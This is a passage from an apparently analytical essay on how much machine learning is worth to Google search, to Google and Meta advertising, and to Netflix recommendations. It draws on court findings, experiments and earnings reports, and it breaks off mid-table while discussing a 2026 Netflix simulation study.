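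Mehta considered the effect small and took it as a sign of monopoly power. A company with strong competitors should lose many customers when its product gets noticeably worse, and Google lost less than 1% of its revenue. Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer who set up the experiments and has worked on ranking for more than 18 years, disagreed. In posts from May 2025 that Search Engine Roundtable collected, he wrote that the judge "thought these numbers were small instead of big" and that they were big.

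The loss is minor as a share of revenue, but $690 million a year would pay nearly 1,400 engineers $500,000 each, so it can make sense for Google to spend heavily on a single IS point. The percentage matters more for the court's question of whether competition disciplines Google, while the dollar figure matters more for calculating a model's net value.

Moulton also objected that the quality score and the measured growth in use are both very noisy, so comparing them understates the true connection. Random error in a measure of quality is known to weaken its apparent relationship with everything else. He said that people attempt fewer tasks when results get worse, and that he had worked on a slide showing enormous user growth from ranking improvements. He has first-hand knowledge but also a professional stake in the answer, and he never saw the effect on revenue because Google separates its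 search and advertising staff.

Nobody can safely extrapolate from a one-point loss of quality to the whole system. Nayak warned that the effects of larger losses might not scale linearly. By simple multiplication, a ten-point loss would cost between 6.6% and 9.9% of revenue, but people may tolerate slightly worse results and then leave in large numbers once searches fail often enough. Three months may also be too short for people to change a habit, and the effect could change over time, as it did in Facebook's experiment with its quality controls.

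The size of an IS point is hard to picture. Google's engineers compare changes in the score to the effect of removing Wikipedia from the results, but Moulton said that to his knowledge nobody had run that experiment.

The test also degraded ranking as a whole, including Navboost, so it does not isolate the effect of machine learning. To measure that effect, Google would have to switch off RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed for a random group of users, retune the remaining signals to compensate as well as possible, and measure the loss in quality. The 2020 result would then help to convert that loss into revenue. The real figure isn't public, but if the learned signals were worth a hypothetical two IS points, they would have brought in roughly $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion at 2020 revenue, before the cost of running them.

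### Default placement and click data

Google's profits have at least two other explanations. One is that Google pays to be the default search engine. Mehta found that in 2021 it paid Apple and other companies, mostly browser and phone makers, more than $26 billion for default placement. That was more than a sixth of its search revenue that year, whereas losing an IS point reduced search revenue by less than a hundredth. The first figure is a price and the second an effect, so they aren't directly comparable, but the payments show how much Google thought defaults were worth.

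Microsoft's browser, Edge, offers more direct evidence of the power of defaults. Mehta found that Bing, the default on Edge, received about 80% of Edge users' queries but only about 6% of queries in the US market as a whole. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because people who dislike Bing may also avoid Edge, but the gap is so wide that defaults must still matter a great deal.

Default placement also affects what the 2020 experiment could measure. People who never chose their search engine are less likely to switch when it gets a little worse, so some of the revenue Google kept during the test may have depended on its default-placement contracts. A search engine without those contracts might lose far more revenue from the same drop in quality.

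Click data is the other alternative explanation. PPC Land reports that Google processes nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. If Google's users type a rare query 90 times in 13 months, its rivals would receive it about ten times, split among them. Even a simple table like Navboost works better with more clicks, so a rival with equally good engineers would still be at a disadvantage.

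Machine learning may weaken this advantage. According to Nayak, Google's learned models have needed less and less data, sometimes only 90 or 60 days' worth. He also said that a few hundred pairs of queries and results could be enough to approximate certain signals. If he is right, a competitor with good models could make up for much of its shortage of clicks. But Google was resisting an order to share its data at the time and argued that sharing would let competitors imitate its rankings, so it had a reason to emphasise how much a rival could do with a small amount of data.

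Google's profit cannot sensibly be divided into separate shares for defaults, clicks and machine learning, because each affects the others. Defaults bring in queries, and clicks on the results improve the ranking. Better ranking makes people more content to stay with the default. Separate models choose the advertisements that earn money from the queries. If removing any one of these would halve the profit, crediting each with half would bring the total to more than 100%. Incremental value avoids this problem because it measures the effect of one change at a time, with everything else in place.

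### What the court ordered

In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors. According to PPC Land, they will receive the user data behind RankEmbed and Glue, a statistical model of how people interact with the results page. The RankEmbed data includes 70 days of search logs and scores from human raters. Competitors will not receive the models or the signals those models produce, and must build their own.

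The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued in December with the final judgment, summarises the other remedies. Google must disclose information about its index of web pages and supply some search results and text advertisements to competitors. Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also declined to ban all payments for default placement, because he expected a ban to harm other companies. Google may therefore still pay to be the default, which was probably its largest advantage.

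The order could eventually provide evidence about what drives Google's success. If competitors receive the data and their results improve sharply, data was a large part of what they lacked. If their results improve but few people switch to them, defaults and habit probably matter more than ranking.

That evidence will not be available soon. *Google Appeals DOJ Search Win, Seeks Data-Sharing Stay* (Berg, 2026) reports that Google appealed on 16 January and asked the court to pause the data sharing. *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) quotes an affidavit from Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of Search, who argued that a leak of the company's spam scores would help spammers evade detection. The claim serves Google's interests but is plausible, since spammers adapt to whatever they learn about a filter.

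In May 2026, Judge Mehta denied Google's request to pause its search data sharing duties because the sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google can ask again once a competitor is ready to receive the data, according to Perlman's *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (2026).

The government and Google are both appealing. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding, and argues in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." According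 to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the two sides jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as 9 December.

### AI-written answers

Google now also uses large language models to answer searches. In AI Mode, a version of its search engine, people read a written answer instead of choosing from a list of links. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones.

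Search use has grown quickly, but income has not kept pace. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that search queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years, and credited the company's investment in AI. Search revenue rose 12% in the same quarter. That is strong growth for such a large business, but *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that revenue growth had slowed for the second quarter in a row, and that Google gave AI Mode's lower earnings as one reason.

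The advertising figures fit this explanation. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found in Alphabet's filing that people clicked on 8% more advertisements than a year earlier and that each click cost advertisers 4% more. Together these account for the 12% rise in revenue, since 1.08 × 1.04 is about 1.12. Clicks rose 11% over the first nine months of the year, so their growth had slowed by the third quarter even as queries accelerated. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, concludes that AI Mode is growing faster than the revenue it brings in, and considers all but one of the causes Google gives for the slowdown to be temporary.

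None of this comes from a controlled experiment. More queries alone are weak evidence that people find search more useful, because they may instead be asking several follow-up questions where one search used to be enough. Bing's faulty results also produced more queries.

Last year's revenue is also a poor baseline, because the competition has changed. The court described AI chatbots as a serious new threat to search engines, and someone who dislikes a page of links can now ask ChatGPT instead. The relevant baseline is what Google would earn today if it offered only links.

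Suppose 100 searches used to earn Google $100, and ten of them would move to chatbots if Google offered no written answers. It would then earn $90. With written answers, it keeps all 100 searches, but 20 of them take place in AI Mode and earn 60 cents each, so Google earns $92 in total. Its revenue has fallen by 8%, but is $2 higher than it would have been without written answers. If the 20 written answers add more than $2 to Google's costs, it loses money by offering them.

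## Predicting responses to advertisements at Google and Meta

Predicting responses to advertisements earns Google money directly, because the predictions determine which advertiser gets each space, while better search results earn money indirectly by keeping people loyal to its search engine. Rijo (2026), in *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%*, puts Google's advertising revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $82 billion. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in $63.06 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

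### How the auction uses a prediction

Each time someone opens a results page or scrolls through a feed, the platform holds an automatic auction for the advertising space. Advertisers typically bid, or let the platform bid for them, an amount per click or per conversion. A conversion is a purchase, sign-up or other action that the advertiser wants and that the platform credits to the advertisement. In the July 2026 earnings call published by Meta (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described a system in which businesses pay only when Meta achieves results for them. The platform therefore bears the risk that people will ignore an advertisement, and it ranks the candidates by

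expected income per showing = bid × predicted probability of a click or conversion

Common Thread Collective, a marketing agency, lists the same two factors in Meta's traditional ranking. Meta's guidance for advertisers also lists a score for the advertisement's quality.

Suppose two advertisers compete for one space, and the winner pays its full bid for each click.

| Advertisement | Bid per click | True click rate | Expected income per showing |
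|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 1% | $0.020 |
| B | $0.50 | 5% | $0.025 |

The platform should show B. If its model overestimates A's click rate at 1.5%, A appears to be worth $0.030 per showing and wins. The platform then earns $0.020 per showing instead of $0.025, so the error costs it a fifth of what it could have earned. An estimate below 1.25% would have cost it nothing, because B would still have won. A more accurate model increases the platform's earnings only when it changes which ad wins or what the advertiser pays.

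The simplest baseline ranks advertisements by bid alone, as the search company GoTo.com did in the late 1990s. That method picks A, so using the true click rates as well raises income by 25%. But a platform can learn an advertisement's average click rate by counting, without machine learning. A model can raise income further when it distinguishes between people who click at different rates. Suppose half the audience clicks on B 9% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, while everyone clicks on A 1% of the time. A platform that knows only the averages always shows B and earns $0.025 per showing. A platform that uses a model to distinguish the two groups shows B to the first, earning $0.045, and A to the second, earning $0.020. Its average is $0.0325, which is 30% more.

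In practice, both companies have usually charged winners less than their bids, roughly the lowest price that would have beaten the next-best offer. With correct predictions, B would pay 40 cents a click. The platform would earn $0.020 per showing, and B would keep the other $0.005 of value. With the mistaken prediction, A would pay $1.67 a click and the platform would earn about $0.017. The error would reduce the platform's income by a sixth and eliminate B's gain, so good predictions are worth something to advertisers as well as to the platform.

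### Click prediction before deep learning

Two papers describe the models used in these auctions before deep learning replaced them. *Ad Click Prediction: A View from the Trenches* (McMahan and colleagues, 2013) explains how Google used logistic regression with billions of possible features, such as words in the query and in the advertisement. The system updated its weights as new clicks arrived and set most weights to zero to save memory.

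One refinement adjusted each weight at its own speed, quickly for rare features and slowly for common ones. It reduced ranking errors by 11.2%, counting an error whenever the model rated a showing without a click above one with a click. The team considered even a 1% reduction large. Unusually, the paper also listed ideas that had not helped, including dropout, a technique that had worked well in neural networks for images.

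*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He et al., 2014) describes a model that combined logistic regression with decision trees. Its error, measured relative to that of a baseline that always predicts the average click rate, was more than 3% lower than that of either method alone. The ten most useful features, out of hundreds, accounted for about half of the model's predictive power, and all ten described the past behaviour of the user or the advertisement. Retraining the model daily instead of weekly reduced errors by about 1%.

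Because clicks are rare, the Facebook team trained on every click but only a sample of the other showings, and this distorts the probabilities. If one showing in 1,000 gets a click and the team keeps 1% of the rest, the click rate in the training data is about 9%. If p is the model's prediction and w is the share of unclicked showings kept, the corrected probability is

p / (p + (1 − p) / w)

When p is 9.1% and w is 1%, this gives 0.1% again. The correction matters because the auction, unlike a spam filter, multiplies the probability by a sum of money.

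Neither paper reports how much revenue the improvements brought in. Google's advertising business already relied on older machine learning in 2013, when it took in more than $50 billion, so deep learning's incremental value is what it has added since.

### What Andromeda, Lattice and GEM do

Meta must retrieve and rank thousands of advertisements within milliseconds, according to *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), a post on its engineering blog. That is too little time to run its largest model on every candidate, so Meta divides the work.

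Andromeda handles the first step, retrieval. It searches a huge stock of advertisements for those that might suit the person and passes a much shorter list to the ranking models. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*, reports that a recent version considers a wider range of each business's products. Retrieval has to be fast, and no later model can choose an advertisement that Andromeda has left out.

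The ranking models then estimate how likely the person is to click or buy. Meta used to run a separate model for each combination of app and advertiser's goal. Its Lattice design replaces many of these with fewer, larger, shared models. Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) states that the company had eliminated about 100 models since 2023, through Lattice and other changes, and planned to consolidate another 200. Sharing a model helps most where data are scarce. If few people install a certain kind of game after seeing it advertised on Facebook, a shared model can also learn from those who installed it after seeing it advertised on Instagram.

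GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, is a very large neural network that learns from long histories of what people did across Meta's apps. It mostly affects the choice of advertisements indirectly. Rijo (2026) explains in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* that Meta uses it to teach hundreds of smaller models that choose advertisements in real time. Meta (2025) counts this transfer of knowledge among GEM's main innovations. One common method is distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a large model's estimates. An ordinary training record shows only whether a person clicked on an advertisement. The large model can add an estimate of how likely that click was, such as 3.2%, so the small model gets more information from each record.

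In the second quarter of 2026, Meta added a Generative Recommender to the retrieval stage. It uses a language model to predict the best match from the person's preferences and the content of the advertisements together, instead of scoring every possible advertisement separately. This should help most with new advertisements, which have no history of clicks to learn from.

### The gains Meta reports

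Meta announces most of its gains on earnings calls. PPC Land's *Meta Q1 2026 $56.3B revenue as AI tools double advertiser adoption* and MarketBeat give the figures for the first quarter of 2026. That quarter, Meta also extended its Adaptive Ranking Model, a very large model that it runs when choosing an advertisement.

| Quarter | Change | Reported gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | New recommendation model | About 5% more conversions on Instagram, 3% on Facebook | Rijo |
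| Q3 2025 | New ranking model, in testing | Over 2% more conversions on Instagram | Meta |
| Q3 2025 | Improved Andromeda | 14% higher "ads quality" on Facebook | Meta |
| Q3 2025 | Lattice for app advertisements | Nearly 3% more conversions | Meta |
| Q4 2025 | Larger GEM, learning from sequences | 3.5% more clicks on Facebook, over 1% more conversions on Instagram | Rijo |
| Q1 2026 | Improved Lattice and GEM | Over 6% higher conversion rate for advertisements meant to bring people to a web page | PPC Land |
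| Q1 2026 | Wider use of the Adaptive Ranking Model | 1.6% higher conversion rates on the main parts of Facebook and Instagram | MarketBeat |
| Q2 2026 | GEM with new models of users' interests | 8.3% more clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook | Meta |
| Q2 2026 | Language models, in pilots | 1% more conversions within apps on Instagram | Meta |

*Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) credits GEM with 18.9% more conversions and a 12% higher click rate across Meta's advertising. Rijo points out that the post gives no baseline or period for these figures and does not specify whether they come from A/B tests. The post also mentions further gains of 1.6% to 5.8%, but leaves unclear whether these are included in the 18.9%.

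The table's rows also cannot be added together, because they refer to different apps and goals, some come from pilots, and "ads quality" has no published definition that would let readers convert it into sales.

Advertisement prices offer a rough check on the reported gains. If advertisers pay a fixed amount per conversion, a model that gets 10% more conversions from the same showings should raise the average price of a showing by about 10%. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's average price per advertisement rose by 12%, which Meta attributed to better performance, a stronger economy and exchange rates, partly offset by growth in places where advertisements are cheap. The number of advertisements shown rose by 14%. The size of the reported gains is therefore plausible, but a large part of Meta's growth came from showing more advertisements. In the third quarter, the price rose by 14% and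 the number by 10%, and according to EconoTimes, Meta did not specify how much of the revenue growth came from AI.

One per cent of Meta's advertising revenue is about $2.5 billion a year at the latest rate. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that GEM trains on several thousand of the latest chips. If 5,000 chips ran all year at a hypothetical $3 an hour each, training would cost about $130 million, so a 1% gain in revenue would pay for it 19 times over. This estimate excludes the cost of engineers, failed experiments and running the smaller models for billions of people. Training costs are also rising, because Meta quadrupled GEM's training computation within 12 months.

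An A/B test of an advertising model can also exaggerate its value to the platform. Suppose an advertiser has a budget of $100 a day and Meta gives a new model to half its users. The new model wins more auctions for this advertiser and spends $60 in its half, which leaves $40 for the other half. Revenue in the test is therefore 50% higher with the new model. When everyone gets the new model, the advertiser still spends $100, unless it raises its budget because of better results. Liu, Mao and Kang (2021), researchers at LinkedIn, avoided the problem by splitting each advertiser's budget in two before the test, so that spending under one version could not reduce the budget available to the other.

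### Credited sales and caused sales

A platform credits itself with a conversion when a person buys soon after seeing or clicking on an advertisement. Meta usually counts purchases made within seven days of a click or one day of a view. If someone sees a shop's advertisement on Monday and buys there on Tuesday, the purchase counts as a conversion even if they had planned it for weeks.

The number of sales reported also depends on how they are counted. *Meta Pixel counts more sales from Nov 12* (Rijo, 2026) describes a new default setting that records some conversions on the customer's own device. An advertiser's reported sales can therefore rise without any increase in its actual sales.

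Better prediction can make this problem worse. Suppose Ann will buy a pair of shoes with probability 10% if she sees no advertisement and 10.5% if she sees one, while for Ben the probabilities are 1% and 3%. A platform that uses accurate predictions to advertise to the likeliest buyers will choose Ann. For every 100 people like Ann who see the advertisement, the platform can claim an average of 10.5 sales, but the advertisement causes only half a sale. With 100 people like Ben, it can claim only three sales, but the advertisement causes two of them, four times as many as with people like Ann.

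The same difficulty affects Meta's reported gains. If its A/B tests counted every purchase by the people in each group, the new model would have caused any increase. If they counted only credited purchases, the new model might simply be finding more people like Ann.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports tests by economists at eBay of how many sales the company's search advertising caused. In the first test, eBay stopped advertising on searches that included its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, and continued on Google for comparison. Unpaid search results recovered 99.5% of the lost clicks. People who searched for "ebay shoes" already wanted to reach eBay, so they clicked on the free link when the paid one disappeared. Google may have predicted clicks on such advertisements very accurately, but eBay was paying for visits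 that it would have received anyway.

The economists then tested searches that did not mention eBay. They switched off Google advertisements for 60 days in about 30% of US regions and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. The estimated return was −63%, meaning that eBay got back 37 cents for each dollar it spent. The 95% confidence interval ran from −124% to −3%, so the advertisements probably lost money, though the size of the loss is very uncertain. A conventional analysis of eBay's spending and sales, without an experiment, gave a return of more than 4,100%. After adjusting for time and place, it still gave more than 1,600%, largely because eBay advertised most when people were already keen to shop.

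The advertisements attracted new customers and people who rarely used eBay, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, whose purchases hardly changed. A smaller company could get a very different result, because fewer people would find it without advertising.

### Why most advertisers cannot tell

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) covers 25 large advertising experiments by US retailers and financial firms. Most of the experiments reached millions of people, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with an estimated return of 20% could easily have a true return of −30% or 70%.

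Their explanation is that purchases vary enormously from person to person, while an advertisement costs very little per person. In a typical example from the paper, a shop's customers spend an average of $7 each during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. The campaign costs 14 cents a person. If the shop keeps half of each sale as profit, it needs 28 cents of extra sales per person to break even, and 35 cents to earn a return of 25%. To tell these two outcomes apart, the shop has to detect a difference of 7 cents in average spending when the standard deviation is $75.

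With two groups of equal size and the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power), the number of people required in each group is about

2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

Detecting 7 cents takes 18 million people per group. To show only that the campaign had some effect, the shop would have to detect 35 cents, which takes 720,000 people per group. A large retailer can run the smaller test but seldom the larger one, and a small shop can't run either.

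Companies that don't run experiments usually compare people who saw an advertisement with similar people who did not. Gordon and colleagues tested this approach against randomised trials at Facebook. In their first study, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), they took 15 US trials with 500 million observations of users and tried to reproduce each result without using the random assignment. In half of the trials, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of about three, whichever method they used.

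The second study, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer's *Close Enough?* (2023), covered 663 trials and used more than 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes close to a sale, such as purchases, advertisements raised conversions by 5% in the median trial. The better of two statistical methods gave a median of 24%, and the other gave 64%. The estimates were too high because Facebook's models select people who are likely to respond to each advertisement, and those people differ from everyone else before they see it.

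A 5% increase can still be profitable. If an audience would have spent $1 million anyway, the increase adds $50,000 of sales, or $20,000 of profit before advertising costs at a 40% margin. The campaign would make money if it cost $10,000 but lose money if it cost $30,000. An advertiser who believed the 24% estimate would expect $96,000 of profit and approve the campaign at either price.

### The platforms' reply

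Google and Meta have good answers to some of this. In *Incremental Clicks*, Chan and colleagues (2011), researchers at Google, studied several hundred advertisers that had paused their search campaigns and estimated that unpaid search results did not replace 89% of the lost ad clicks. They used statistical modelling rather than random assignment, and measured clicks rather than sales. An independent experiment also suggests that eBay was unusual. When Coviello, Gneezy and Goette (2017) ran a similar test with the car-shopping website Edmunds.com, the site lost more than half of its paid traffic.

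Meta's strongest evidence comes from lift experiments, in which it withholds a company's advertisements from a random group and compares purchases in the two groups. Gordon and colleagues used such experiments and found that the typical campaign did cause some sales, so their work supports Meta as well as its critics. Meta can also pool the results of many advertisers, which avoids the problem that Lewis and Rao described. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta will turn on product browsing in existing ads on October 28* that Meta tested one new feature across 117,700 advertisers and found 3% more conversions. In 2025, Meta began to offer a setting that aims for sales an advertisement is likely to cause. In the earlier example, this setting would favour Ben over Ann.

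Some of the evidence that Meta presents to investors is weaker. On its July 2026 call, it cited Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that got 13% more purchases after adopting automated campaigns, but Meta chose this example from millions of advertisers. According to EconoTimes, Meta also said in October that businesses that followed its AI assistant's advice got nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion, and spent 9% more than similar businesses that did not. Businesses that take the advice may be growing faster for other reasons. The two figures probably come from separate comparisons, because spending 9% more for 5% more conversions would raise the cost per conversion by about 4%.

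Companies can pay for advertisements for years without testing whether they work. eBay was an expert online retailer with a large team of analysts, yet it paid for advertisements on its own name for years before anyone tested them. The common argument that advertisers would stop paying if advertising did not work has some merit for companies that run good experiments.

### What Apple's tracking limits revealed

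In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused. If someone who had refused saw a shop's advertisement on Instagram and then bought something on the shop's website, Meta often could not connect the two events, so it lost many of the examples it used to train its models to predict who buys what.

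In February 2022, Meta's chief financial officer, David Wehner, estimated that Apple's policy change would cost the company about $10 billion that year. Meta's 2022 revenue was $116.6 billion, about 1% less than the year before, so the estimated loss was around 8% of the revenue it would otherwise have had. Meta made this estimate while campaigning against the policy, and TikTok's growth and a weakening economy also hurt its sales. The $10 billion is also the value of the data and the models together, because each is worth little without the other.

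Wernerfelt, Tuchman, Shapiro and Moakler (2022) measured the value to advertisers more precisely in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*. In a large experiment, they compared campaigns that used purchase data from outside Meta's apps with campaigns that could aim only for clicks. Each type of campaign had a control group that saw none of its advertisements, so the researchers could count the customers gained because of the advertisements. The median cost of gaining a customer was $43.88 with the outside data and would rise by 37%, to $60.19, without it. A shop that earns $50 from a new customer would make about $6 with the data and lose about $10 without it.

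Small advertisers lost the most. This study comes closer than any of Meta's announcements to a proper test of incremental value, because it has a realistic baseline and measures the sales that ads caused. Some of the researchers had worked at Meta, which supplied the data and stood to benefit from the conclusion, but random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss.

Aridor and colleagues (2024) used records from online shops to study the effects of Apple's limits. After the limits began, click rates on advertisements that depended on outside data fell by about 37% compared with advertisements that aimed only for clicks. Shops that relied heavily on Meta also lost revenue relative to those that did not.

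Meta's advertising revenue recovered quickly, growing by 16% in 2023. The company credits better models that can work with fewer direct records of purchases. These probably helped, but about a third of that year's growth came from advertisers based in China, including the fast-growing online retailers Temu and Shein.

### New business and business taken from rivals

Even a perfect lift experiment measures only the advertiser's own sales. Suppose two shops each sell 1,000 pairs of running shoes a month, at a profit of $40 a pair. One spends $3,000 on advertisements and takes 100 sales from the other. An experiment would correctly find that the advertisements raised its sales by 10%. Its profit rises by $4,000 before the cost of the advertisements, and its rival's falls by the same amount. If the rival then buys the same advertisements and wins those sales back, both shops sell 1,000 pairs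 again, but each has paid the platform $3,000.

A better prediction model could make those advertisements more effective at taking customers, and so raise the price both shops are willing to pay. The platform would gain, and its shareholders could count that gain as a return on machine learning, but the sellers as a group would gain nothing.

Advertising on a company's own name often works this way. A rival can buy the space above the company's free link in the search results, so the company may pay to keep customers it already has. Meta now sells similar protection. *Meta sells brands 3 to 24 hour ad windows* (Rijo, 2026) describes a product that shuts out competitors in the same category for three to 24 hours. Market power can also raise a platform's income without any improvement in prediction. In the search case, Judge Mehta found that Google had been able to raise the price of its text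 advertisements without losing business to competitors.

Advertisements can also create new business. A person with unusually narrow feet may buy no running shoes until an advertisement introduces a small company that makes narrow ones. The buyer receives consumer surplus, and the company gains a customer without another shop losing one. Good predictions should be especially useful to such a company, because it cannot afford to advertise to everyone to reach a few thousand people. The heavy losses of small advertisers in Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this.

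To distinguish sales that advertising creates from sales it diverts from other sellers, researchers would have to withhold every seller's advertisements for a product from randomly chosen regions, then compare total sales of that product there with sales elsewhere. A shop cannot run such a test, and a platform has little reason to, since it earns the same whether an advertisement creates a sale or diverts one from another shop.

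## Recommendations at Netflix

Netflix charges a monthly fee, which is the same whether or not a member finds a good film. Apart from the advertisements on its cheaper plan, Netflix therefore gains from better recommendations only if they help to keep subscribers or attract new ones. An advertising platform, by contrast, can earn more each time a better prediction produces a click.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), who both worked at Netflix, report in *The Netflix Recommender System* that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. They also report that the recommender influences about 80% of the hours people stream, and that the rest comes from search. The 80% figure doesn't measure how much less people would watch if Netflix used a cheaper system.

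### From popularity lists to viewing histories

The simplest recommender shows everyone the most-watched titles. Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, a 2013 account of Netflix's methods, calls popularity an obvious baseline because, on average, a member is most likely to watch what most others are watching. A popularity list costs almost nothing to run, but it shows a five-year-old and a fan of crime documentaries the same titles.

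Matrix factorisation gives each user and each title a short list of numbers. It predicts a user's interest in a title by calculating the dot product of their two lists, as Google's RankEmbed does for queries and pages. In this example, each list has two numbers, and the result is a rating in stars.

| | Sitcom (2, 0) | Police drama (0, 2) | Crime comedy (1.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
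| Ben (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |

Ana has given the sitcom four stars and the police drama two, but she hasn't seen the crime comedy. The method predicts that she will give it 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4 stars.

A program finds these numbers by starting with random ones and adjusting them until the results are close to the ratings people have already given. In this example, the first number corresponds to a taste for comedy and the second to a taste for crime, but a real system uses many more numbers, and most have no obvious meaning. The program learns the crime comedy's numbers from everyone's ratings of it, so it can make a prediction for Ana without any information about the plot or cast.

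Netflix continued to use popularity when it adopted this method. Amatriain describes a basic score that is a weighted sum of a title's popularity and the user's predicted rating, with the weights learned from past viewing. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found that their main ranking program worked better with "a pretty healthy dose" of popularity. They also compared two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. People often think the list containing the original version of the series looks more relevant, but the other list, which was more influenced by popularity, did better in an A/B test.

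Basic matrix factorisation ignores the order in which someone watched things. Newer models treat the viewing history as a sequence and calculate a weight for each past title. Suppose Ben watched the sitcom last year and the police drama last night. A plain average of the two titles' numbers is (1, 1). Giving last night's choice a weight of 0.8 and last year's 0.2 produces (0.4, 1.6), which leans heavily towards crime. The model learns how to set these weights during training. Because it calculates Ben's tastes from his history, it needs no stored list of numbers for him, and its recommendations can change after a single new play.

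### What became of the Netflix Prize

In 2006, when Netflix still rented DVDs by post, it offered $1 million to anyone who could make its rating predictor, Cinematch, 10% more accurate. Netflix measured accuracy by squaring each prediction's error, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large errors more weight. If one prediction is off by half a star and another by one and a half, the result is 1.12 stars, compared with a simple average of 1.

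After a year, the leading team had reduced the error by 8.43%. Its members reported more than 2,000 hours of work on a combination of 107 algorithms. Amatriain says Netflix looked at the two best methods in the combination, matrix factorisation and a simple kind of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. Matrix factorisation alone had an error of 0.8914 stars, and a blend of the two had 0.88. The blend's error was about 7.5% lower than Cinematch's, which was about 0.951. The rest of the combination added less than one percentage point to that reduction.

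Netflix put these two methods into production after its engineers adapted them to handle more than 5 billion ratings, instead of the contest's 100 million, and to learn from new ratings as members added them.

The team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the $1 million in 2009 by blending hundreds of models. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes part of its entry, including improved versions of matrix factorisation. Netflix tested some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort. In the net-value formula, the last improvements had a positive incremental value but would have cost more than they were worth.

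The contest's goal of predicting star ratings had also become less useful. As members moved to streaming, Netflix could see what they played and when they stopped, so it no longer had to rely on ratings. A person may give a documentary about famine five stars and still prefer a sitcom after work, so a model that predicts both ratings perfectly could recommend the wrong programme for the evening.

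### The $1 billion estimate

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in 2015 that they thought personalisation and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year. That would be roughly 15% of Netflix's 2015 revenue of about $6.8 billion.

Their reasoning starts with churn, the share of subscribers who leave each month. Churn was in the low single digits, and much of it came from failed payments rather than decisions to cancel. They wrote that Netflix had reduced churn by several percentage points over the years in which it developed its recommender. A subscriber who stays keeps paying, and Netflix doesn't have to spend money finding a replacement.

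Netflix published no calculation for its $1 billion estimate, but a rough one is possible. Netflix had about 65 million members, so if monthly churn fell by one percentage point, 650,000 fewer people would leave each month, or 7.8 million a year. The saving would reach $1 billion a year if each prevented departure was worth $128. If churn fell by three points, each would need to be worth only $43, about five months of fees at a hypothetical $8 a month. The estimate is therefore plausible, but it depends on figures that Netflix did not publish.

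A bigger problem is working out how much of the fall in churn came from recommendations. During the same years, Netflix moved from DVDs to streaming, put its service on more devices and began to release its own series. Each of these changes probably led some subscribers to stay. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also don't name a baseline. The effect they credit to "personalization and recommendations" could be the gain over a list of popular titles or over a page with no recommendations, and the second gain should be larger. They don't give the cost of the system either.

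Netflix had better evidence than a before-and-after comparison of churn. It ran A/B tests for two to six months, keeping each member on the same version throughout, and found several changes a year that clearly improved retention. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt do not make clear whether these tests contributed to the $1 billion estimate.

Changes in retention are hard to measure, even for a company of Netflix's size. If half the members in a test are still subscribers at the end, Netflix needs about 2 million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. So it also tracks engagement, which responds more readily and is strongly correlated with retention. But engagement gains often have no detectable effect on retention, and even more often, a change increases use of one part of the page without increasing total viewing.

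### Replacing the recommender in a simulation

A decade later, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) compared Netflix's system with specific baselines in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, first released in 2025. They used 35 days of viewing by about 2 million US users, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles. They built a statistical model of these choices and simulated what people would have watched with other recommenders. They measured engagement as the chance that a person plays anything on a given day.

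| Recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
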